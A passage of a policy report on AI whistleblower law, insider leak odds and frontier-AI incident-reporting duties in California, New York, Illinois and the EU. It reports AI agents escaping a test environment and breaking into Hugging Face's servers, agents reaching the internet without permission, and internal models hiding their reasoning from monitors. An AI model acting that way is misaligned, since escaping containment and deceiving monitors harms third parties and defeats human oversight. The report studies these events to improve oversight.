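In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that prevented criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies to protect employees who went public after other channels had failed.

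The law has since met some of these demands. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reporting concerns, but only to the company itself. Someone in Kokotajlo's position could now take certain concerns to the attorney general, but SB 53 does not explicitly protect employees who go public, for example by talking to a newspaper. It also does not mention companies taking back equity.

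### The federal bill and its proposed amendments

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025. It would protect both employees and contractors throughout the country, and would stop employers from using arbitration clauses to keep disputes out of court. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Great American AI Act, a broader bipartisan draft, also included whistleblower protections, but the July 2026 FRONTIER Act dropped them.

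The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that helps insiders raise concerns, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, support Grassley's bill but want to strengthen it. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) sets out their amendments. The most important one for a red line on self-improvement would change the bill's danger standard. As drafted, this standard protects workers only if they report a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, so the employer can defend itself by pointing to any response it made. In the case of the 400 changes, the company could point to its 400 approvals. AIWI and CARMA's amendment would protect workers who report the danger itself.

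They would also add breaches of state AI laws. Without that change, an engineer who reported a breach of a future California cap might have no federal protection, because the breach would not violate federal law. Other amendments would protect people who help a colleague report or who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal.

The bill also leaves out many outside evaluators, who test a company's models but work for another organisation. AIWI and CARMA would cover anyone to whom a developer gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Definitions of who is covered have mattered a great deal in finance. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary. Congress closed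 that gap in 2010.

Several amendments would protect workers' pay, jobs and immigration status. Anthropic's engineers have a median pay of about $557,000, according to self-reported data, with roughly half in equity, and courts have not settled whether back pay includes unvested equity. The amendments would explicitly include it. An employer who punished a worker within 90 days of a report would be presumed to have retaliated, and a court could protect the worker's job during the case. Workers whose visas depend on their employer could receive permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while their complaint was pending.

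AIWI and CARMA also propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $50 million, or 5,000 times California's maximum fine. Managers who knowingly retaliated could face up to a year in prison, or five years if the worker had reported a danger to the public.

Finally, the amendments would forbid contracts that discourage reporting, even if the employer never enforced them. They would also protect workers who go public when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. Classified information would remain excluded. Protecting public disclosure would meet the Right to Warn letter's main unmet demand, but companies have more reason to resist this amendment than any other.

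### Trade secrets and security

Employers worry that broad whistleblower protection would let staff reveal trade secrets or use safety complaints to gain leverage in ordinary workplace disputes. Several industry groups opposed SB 53 or asked for changes, according to a California State Assembly analysis, although Anthropic supported the bill. Some critics also doubt that AI needs special rules. *More on SB 53* argues that the whistleblower provisions have serious side effects and notes that California already had significant general protections.

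The concern about secrets is stronger for self-improvement than for most safety problems. The best evidence that an AI system had improved its successor might be the improved training code. If an employee published that code, other developers, including some with weaker safeguards, could copy the method. A confidential report to a government office is much less risky, but the office still has to keep the material secure, and state officials may have little experience protecting something a foreign government would want to steal.

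The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from trade secret liability when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Because of that condition, an engineer who sent the attorney general code from a lawful but alarming experiment might be protected from dismissal by a whistleblower statute and still face a trade secret claim. If the experiment crossed a statutory red line, the engineer could claim the immunity too.

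Secure channels would address part of the employers' concern and might also reassure workers. LawAI found that California's external channels aren't required to be anonymous or confidential. The Illinois law is meant to exempt covered employees' reports from public records requests, but the exemption refers to reports made under section 30, and the whistleblower provisions are in section 20. This looks like a drafting mistake, which the legislature could fix before anyone needs the exemption.

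## How often do insiders speak, and what follows?

Nobody knows how often insiders report serious wrongdoing, because cases in which everyone stays silent rarely come to light. But researchers can work out who exposed the frauds that did become public.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) tried to identify who first revealed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles per case. In about 30% of cases, the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Of the remaining 152 cases, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed about 15%, journalists and industry regulators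 13% each, and auditors about 10%. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, exposed 7%.

Employees often come across evidence of fraud in their normal work, while outsiders have to search for it. A red line on AI self-improvement would probably depend on employees even more, because the financial accounts that auditors and short sellers study don't show who designed a training run. However, the 17% figure is the share of exposed frauds that employees revealed, so the chance that an employee exposes any given fraud could be much lower.

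Of the 27 employee whistleblowers, 37% hid their identity (45% according to the paper's introduction). Among those who gave their names, 82% lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. That is only about 14 people, and the introduction describes the retaliation as alleged. The sample may understate the usual retaliation, since employees who expected the worst probably kept quiet. But these were major scandals, and someone who raises a smaller problem with a manager may face much less.

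Legal protection may not change this quickly. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the whistleblower provisions of the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act had any effect, though they had only about two years of data after it passed. Enforcement can also be slow. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of John Barnett, who reported safety problems at Boeing. OSHA, which also handles retaliation complaints in aviation, took nearly four years to investigate his complaint, and the case was still unresolved when he died three years later.

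### Paying people to report

Some laws pay whistleblowers as well as protecting them. Under the False Claims Act, a US law on fraud against the government, a private citizen can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Such suits are much more common in health care, where the government is a major customer. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. The difference remained after they took account of regulation and of how hierarchical each industry was. Rewards may also deter fraud in the first place. Heemin Lee of Baruch College studied companies subject to state laws with similar rewards, and the results suggest that they do, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?*

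The SEC has its own reward programme, which pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives examples of tips that helped enforcement. One led the agency to open an investigation into a possible ongoing fraud, and another led it to expand the charges. A third whistleblower identified witnesses and documents, which saved staff a lot of time, but received nothing because the SEC had not collected any money. These examples are the programme's successes, so they are weak evidence about the average tip.

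Business groups argue that large rewards encourage employees to bypass internal reporting. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) recommended capping rewards at $15 million, and at 10% for people who sue without reporting internally first. However, three-quarters of SEC award recipients had first tried to solve the problem inside their organisation, according to *Call on AI Companies*.

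Rewards might also attract baseless claims. Dyck and colleagues found that frivolous suits made up a smaller share of the total in health care than elsewhere, but an agency that accepts tips from anyone can still receive many useless ones. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. Casey and Niblett, in *Noise Reduction*, warn that good information can get lost among the bad.

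A reward that grows with the penalty also gives people a reason to wait while the violation gets worse. The SEC reduced eight awards in 2025 for unreasonable delay. Such delays would be a serious problem for an AI red line, because the report may arrive after the more capable model exists.

Whistleblowers also can't count on being paid. SEC awards fell from more than $255 million in fiscal 2024 to just over $60 million in 2025, and the agency then rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

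A similar programme for AI would currently pay very little. Even 30% of SB 53's usual maximum fine of $1 million would be $300,000, well below the median annual pay of Anthropic's engineers. Under the SEC's rules, a whistleblower would receive nothing from a $1 million fine, because the penalty has to exceed $1 million. A fixed payment, or compensation for several years of lost earnings, would make more sense for people giving up so much.

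AI employees can sometimes use the SEC's programme itself. In July 2024, OpenAI employees complained to the SEC that the company had made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards and ask permission before sharing confidential information with federal authorities. The case was still unresolved in June 2025, according to Wilson and colleagues. The programme applies only to breaches of securities law, such as misleading investors about safety, so it would not cover dangerous research that the company had described honestly.

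### How the chance of a leak depends on the number who know

Insiders combine in the same way as independent channels of detection. If each of n insiders has a probability p of reporting a violation within a year, the chance of at least one report is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person has a 1% chance of speaking, 200 insiders give an 87% chance of a report, but 10 insiders give only 10%.

The 1% is an assumption. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate the real figure from three secrets that eventually came out. They were the internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden exposed, the Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials withheld treatment from men with syphilis, and faulty forensic science at the FBI. In Grimes's model, the chance that a secret has leaked after t years is:

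L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ])

Grimes estimated p, the chance of a leak per person per year, by assuming that each secret had at least a 50% chance of leaking by the time it did. The estimates were about 4 in a million for the NSA and Tuskegee cases and 245 in a million for the FBI case. Even at the lowest rate, a secret shared by more than about 2,500 people would have at least a 5% chance of leaking within five years.

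The table uses the simpler formula to show the chance of at least one report within a year.

| People who know | 1% chance each | 0.1% chance each | 0.0245% chance each (Grimes's highest estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 18% | 5% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.2% |

Judging by Grimes's rates, 1% seems very optimistic, but the rates are rough. Grimes chose figures to make secrecy look easy. For example, the NSA estimate counts all 30,000 of the agency's staff, and if only 300 had known, the rate would be about 100 times higher. Grimes also acknowledged that the rates may be too high, because they come only from secrets that were exposed. In addition, the formula never puts the chance of a leak in the first year above 63%, no matter how many people know.

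More fundamentally, insiders don't all have the same fixed chance of speaking. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses an argument by the philosopher Charles Pigden that the chance of defection depends on what insiders would gain and lose by it. Insiders also influence each other. After the death of Joshua Dean, another Boeing whistleblower, ten more employees made their concerns public. A dismissal could have the opposite effect. If it cut each person's chance of speaking from 1% to 0.2%, the chance that at least one of 200 insiders speaks would fall from 87% to 33%.

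### How automation removes witnesses

Grimes concluded that secrets probably last because few people know them, not because those people are unusually discreet. This is a problem for a red line on self-improvement, because automating AI research leaves fewer people who could report a violation. Suppose a company needs 200 researchers to design its next model, then automates the work until 10 people supervise the agents that do it. If each person has a 1% chance of speaking, the chance of at least one report falls from 87% to 10%, even if the company makes no effort to hide anything. To restore the original chance, each of the 10 would need an 18% chance of speaking.

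Crossing this line therefore reduces the number of people who could report it. The more completely a company crosses it, the fewer people it needs, whereas a larger fraud usually needs more accomplices.

The people who remain may also be less likely to speak, because the company can choose them for their loyalty and they may be personally responsible for what happened. The engineer who approved 400 changes in twenty minutes, for example, would have to report their own carelessness. But fear of liability can sometimes lead people to speak. Dyck and colleagues thought it was relevant for 35% of the employees who gave their names. Lighter penalties for people who report themselves might therefore persuade the engineer to come forward.

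Automation would probably be gradual, so many people would witness it. The other 190 researchers would notice that agents were doing their work. They might not know how carefully the remaining staff reviewed the agents' output, but they could tell a regulator where to look. Whistleblowing is therefore likely to be most useful early, before those researchers move to other projects or leave.

### Could AI agents report violations?

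AI agents could also report wrongdoing themselves, since they see the work in detail and have no careers to lose. Tests published by mid-2026 found that agents can raise concerns internally or report wrongdoing to outsiders, according to *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026). One of these tests, WhistleBench, also counts writing a file without permission as a report. Its designers varied the task's complexity, the moral framing, the agent's instructions and the available tools.

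These tests show that agents can report, but they don't show that a regulator could rely on agents to do so. A company controls its agents' instructions and tools, so it could cut off their access to email or tell them to leave compliance to someone else. Whistleblower laws protect people, so they wouldn't stop a company from retraining a model that reported too much. The agents might also conceal their own violations. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), anonymous insiders said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it.

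False alarms could be an even bigger problem. Suppose agents check 100,000 research jobs a year, of which 20 cross a red line. If they detect 90% of the violations and wrongly flag 1% of the lawful jobs, they will produce 18 correct reports and about 1,000 false ones. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever violations are rare. An agent that sees only part of a project may not know that a manager approved the work in a meeting. And if two people can send the SEC 12,000 tips in a year, a company's agents could easily overwhelm a small government office.

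Agents' reports would probably work better as leads for a human investigator than as accusations sent straight to a regulator. The investigator should not work for the team under suspicion, and an outside evaluator with access to the company's records might be the best choice. Someone would still have to read the reports, but a few independent reviewers could cover much more work than they could inspect themselves.

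### What AI insiders did in 2025 and 2026

AI employees have had good reason to be cautious about official channels. Wilson and colleagues quote an anonymous survey in which one employee expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" for using them. Another thought that telling journalists anonymously might be the most effective option, and a third did not know of any government channel. These are individual answers, so they don't show how common such views are. AIWI has designed a wider survey for staff at six frontier companies, with trivial questions about the industry to screen out people who don't work there. Not every company welcomes this kind of attention. One sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign about internal whistleblower channels, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

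Several insiders have resigned publicly instead. Barrett's *AI safety shake-up* (2026) reported that safety researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026. Jacob Coxon's resignation that September, after three years at Anthropic, was much more prominent. His posts accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon gave up his equity to leave, and told Mills that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

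Coxon's claims were mainly a judgement about risk, which no investigation could simply confirm or refute. But people still working at Anthropic supported them, including Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team and replied that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Within a week, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a general slowdown, while President Trump, Nvidia's chief executive and the Chinese authorities dismissed the fears (Martindale, 2026, *AI leaders clash over safety fears*). The resignation probably added to the pressure on companies, but they were already dealing with the aftermath of a serious incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

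The Hugging Face incident also figured in a dispute over OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, at the start of October (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not give details. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

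*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by advocates for AI whistleblowers, adds that Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. It also notes that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI had signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

The dismissals are a fact, but retaliation is only alleged, as it is in the case of the OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January. Even if the three researchers are right, the law might not help them much, because SB 53 does not cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. The researchers said the company's handling of the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely. If so, it made everyone who stayed less likely to report, including people with no connection to the dispute.

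Some insiders were still willing to talk anonymously. In November, more than two dozen sources told Mills about a debate inside OpenAI and Anthropic over whether unreleased models were too dangerous to release, and whether to train new ones at all. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Outsiders can't check this, but neither company dismissed the concern in its reply. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. Both companies had already taken these steps, so the article didn't prompt them.

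The number of sources suggests that AI employees leak more readily than Grimes's rates imply. Even if 10,000 people had known enough to talk, the highest rate would predict only two or three leaks in a year. But telling a journalist that colleagues are worried is much easier than giving a regulator evidence of a particular violation, and some of the sources may not have been employees.

Staff have probably had more influence through collective pressure than through formal reports. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), researchers and other employees said they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group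 that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI said its policy positions came from what it was seeing in its own technology, and Curi notes that companies were also responding to a political backlash.

This influence depends on how hard the researchers are to replace. Top AI scientists are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety to keep them. If AI systems could do these researchers' work, a threat to resign would have much less influence.

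## Which AI incidents must developers report today?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted laws requiring frontier developers to report incidents, so governments don't have to wait for an employee willing to risk their career. These duties mostly apply only after an AI system has caused harm. This seriously limits their use in enforcing a red line on self-improvement, because a system could help build more capable successors for months without hurting anyone.

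### The duties in four jurisdictions

California's SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws already in force. Since January 2026, frontier developers have had to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any critical safety incident involving their frontier models. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of incident:

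- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

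Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm, and it excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception. The catastrophic risk category is narrow because the law sets a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Members of the public can also file reports, but the office doesn't have to review them.

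New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect on 1 January 2027, give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The deadline also starts running earlier. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul proposed California's deadline and a duty to report only definite incidents, but New York legislators insisted that companies report when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. The Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315 likewise starts the 72 hours when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief. Under California's wording, a company could argue that it has not "discovered" an incident while it is still investigating.

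The state laws are similar in most other respects. Illinois uses California's four categories almost word for word, and *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, describes New York's law as otherwise quite similar to California's. However, New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*).

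The European Union's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm. Companies can comply by signing its Code of Practice, which details what the Act requires of general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta has not, so it must show that it complies another way. Kodama and Chen list four reporting deadlines under the Code: two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for one or more deaths, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

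| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California, with an exemption for university research | Same threshold as California | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver |
| What triggers a report | Death, injury, catastrophe, or deception that raises catastrophic risk | Similar to California | Same as California | Serious harm, a serious cybersecurity breach, or disruption to critical infrastructure |
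| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from knowledge or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | A state office | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 for signatories, with enforcement from August 2026 |

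The public will learn little directly from these reports. California and Illinois exempt them from public records requests. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information every year from 1 January 2027, and Illinois must do the same by 1 January 2029. Under the Code of Practice, reports go to the AI Office. A rival company or an outside researcher may therefore learn how many incidents occurred, but not which developers were involved or what went wrong.

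### How the Hugging Face hack came to light

The first big test of these duties came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI published a preliminary account that month and a fuller one, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in August. The dates below come mainly from those accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission |
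| 10–12 July | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 28–29 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed report, and OpenAI adds two updates |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish an independent one |

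The victim, Hugging Face, found the intrusion, stopped it and announced it before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. Once OpenAI made the connection, it disclosed its role within a day, faster than any of the laws would have required. If the laws had applied and the reporting period had started on 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report under a 72-hour rule and until 4 August under California's law.

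A shorter deadline would therefore have made no difference unless it had started running much earlier. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs about eight weeks before the disclosure, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand the significance of those signs. A deadline that runs from reasonable belief might start sooner than one that runs from discovery, though this would depend on whose knowledge counts as the company's. In late May there was no victim yet, so the state laws would probably not have required a report even if everyone at OpenAI had understood the signs.

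The first accounts were also incomplete. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it said the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. The warning signs from May, probably the most useful fact for a regulator, first appeared in the August report. California and Illinois let developers amend their initial reports but don't require them to. The EU's Code requires an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report on its root causes within 60 days of its resolution.

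### Why California's law did not require a report

California officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the law's four incident categories clearly did not apply. There were no reports of death or injury, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion.

The deception category is harder to rule out. SB 53's exception to it covers only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer and subvert the developer's controls. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and nobody had asked them to defeat OpenAI's own security. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstated the exception when it reported that SB 53 expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

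OpenAI would still have had to report the incident only if the models had used deceptive techniques against it, and breaking through a security control is not necessarily deception. The incident would also have had to demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI later called it a "warning shot" that showed the possibility of losing control of AI, which would help a regulator argue that point. The state's conclusion may well be right, but it isn't obvious from the text, so a company would have had a reasonable legal argument for not reporting. The developer is also the first to decide whether its own incident qualifies.

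OpenAI did report the hack to law enforcement and other authorities, a spokesperson told Bloomberg. The law played no part in that decision, so we can infer little from it about what a less open company would do. When KQED published its article, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of the hack becoming public, and none of these events triggered the California law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Nobody outside the companies knows how many earlier breakouts there were.

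### The political response

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, defended it in July, telling KQED that it was a strong law that Governor Newsom had been willing to sign, though more work remained. By September, Wiener was saying that Newsom had made a mistake in vetoing SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill, and signing SB 53 instead.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" would extend the definition to failed attacks. Because the definition requires a third party, it fits the Hugging Face hack but would miss an agent that stayed inside the company's network and rewrote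 the training code for its successor.

One possible motive for the request is commercial. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), technology executive Darren Kimura says that smaller competitors may not be able to absorb the costs as easily as OpenAI. OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it would benefit if rivals had to adopt them too. But a company that sincerely wanted to be careful without falling behind would ask for the same thing, so we can't infer much about OpenAI's motives from the request.

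California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need an incident report to act. His office opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued the company on 16 November, claiming that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

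The lawsuit shows that a state can sue a developer over an incident that the reporting law doesn't cover, at least when the incident is public. It may also discourage companies that discover similar breaches from disclosing them voluntarily, because OpenAI published far more than the law required and then faced a subpoena and a lawsuit. Hugging Face would probably have kept investigating even if OpenAI had said nothing, but an incident involving AI self-improvement may have no victim outside the company to start an investigation.

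*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a review of SB 53 that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November, calls the law a critical first step. It identifies three remaining tasks for California: strengthening the system of organisations that evaluate AI, making sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and responding to the possibility of recursive self-improvement. New York and Illinois will soon have the problem that California has just discovered. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July, four days before the agents obtained the Hugging Face credentials, and the law's definition of a critical safety incident has the same gap as California's.

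### Would EU rules have covered the hack?

The EU's Code comes closer to covering the hack, because it requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt and the damage is modest. The agents compromised both OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, so the hack seems to qualify whether the Code means a breach of the developer's security or of someone else's. If the five-day deadline ran from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, it would have had until 25 July to report.

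The main difficulty is that the AI Act may not cover the model that drove most of the attack. As Kodama and Chen point out, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell, so the company could argue that the exclusion applied. That argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI contrasted with the pre-release model and had apparently already released. Sol's agents played a smaller part, but they copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

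EU rules therefore probably covered at least part of the incident, but the Commission could not yet have punished a failure to report it, since its enforcement powers were not due to begin until August. The exclusion for research models is a much bigger problem for a red line on self-improvement, because companies may keep for themselves the models that do the most to build their successors.

### Self-improvement that harms nobody

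Suppose a frontier company lets its AI agents design and run the training of its next model, with nobody checking the work. The new model is much more capable and has not yet hurt anyone. In California, Illinois and New York, the company would probably have no incident to report, because it authorised the work and the agents did not deceive it. The EU's reporting deadlines would not apply either, because there has been no serious harm, breach or disruption.

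For the same reason, the engineer who approved an agent's 400 changes in twenty minutes would not have to report anything. If the agent had made another change and hidden it from the company's monitoring, that might fall within the deception category, provided the change demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is the only way harmless self-improvement could trigger a state reporting duty today, and it depends on the company discovering the deception. The deception category does not cover an agent that does exactly what a reckless company asks.

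SB 53 also has a reporting channel better suited to the problem. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. By default, they must do this every three months, even if no incident has occurred. Illinois has copied this duty. A company that thought automated research might lead to a loss of control would have to include that assessment in its summary.

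But the duty applies only to assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model will help create weapons of mass destruction, commit serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. If a company concluded that its agents had doubled the speed of research without making any of these more likely, it could leave the acceleration out of its summaries. A start-up with billions in investment but no product would be exempt from the summaries altogether, even if its whole purpose was to automate AI research.

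The public reports that accompany new models don't fill the gap. California and Illinois require developers to publish one when they deploy a model, that is, when they make it available to a third party. So a company that used a model only to develop the next one would not have to publish anything about it.

The best public evidence on self-improvement has therefore come from voluntary arrangements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on unusually deep access to the company. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the conclusions, and they let the company being assessed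 decide how much of the evidence outsiders see.

### Models below the compute threshold

All of these duties depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer used to train a model. The three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so this is a first-hand account from one of the companies that legislators most wanted to cover.

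SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic as a company. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a single model above the threshold, and the word "most" suggests that at least one of Anthropic's models was above it. But a frontier developer must report only incidents that involve its frontier models. California and Illinois merely encourage reports about its other models. If one of the smaller Claude models deceived Anthropic, or even caused a death, Anthropic would apparently have no duty under SB 53 to report it.

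How many models fall below the threshold depends partly on which training the law counts. California and Illinois both count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (further training in which a model is rewarded for good results) or other material modification. For example, a company might use 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total of 9 × 10²⁵ is below the threshold. If a later update used another 2 × 10²⁵, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the updated model would be a frontier model. If Kaplan's figures leave out some of this later training, a few of the Claude models could be above the threshold after all.

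New York's original act also used 10²⁶, and AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* reports that the March 2026 amendments brought the law closer to California's. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it probably covers many models that the state laws miss. A recital to the AI Act also counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which the state laws don't mention. This matters for automated research because producing training data is one of the main ways AI systems already help build their successors.

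None of these rules measures the self-improvement that a red line would limit, and self-improvement could even take a model out of SB 53's scope. If an AI system discovered a method that halved the computation needed to train a model, from 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to 7.5 × 10²⁵, the company could train an equally capable model without having to report incidents involving it under SB 53. Many companies would use the saved computation to train a bigger model, which would still be covered, but the law does not require them to.

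The threshold excludes most academic researchers and hobbyists, which was part of its purpose. SB 53 states that it aims to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Someone who downloads a very large model and fine-tunes it at home probably doesn't become a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing power they used or intended to use themselves. The university group and the hobbyist from the earlier deterrence example would not have to report anything, whatever their agents did.

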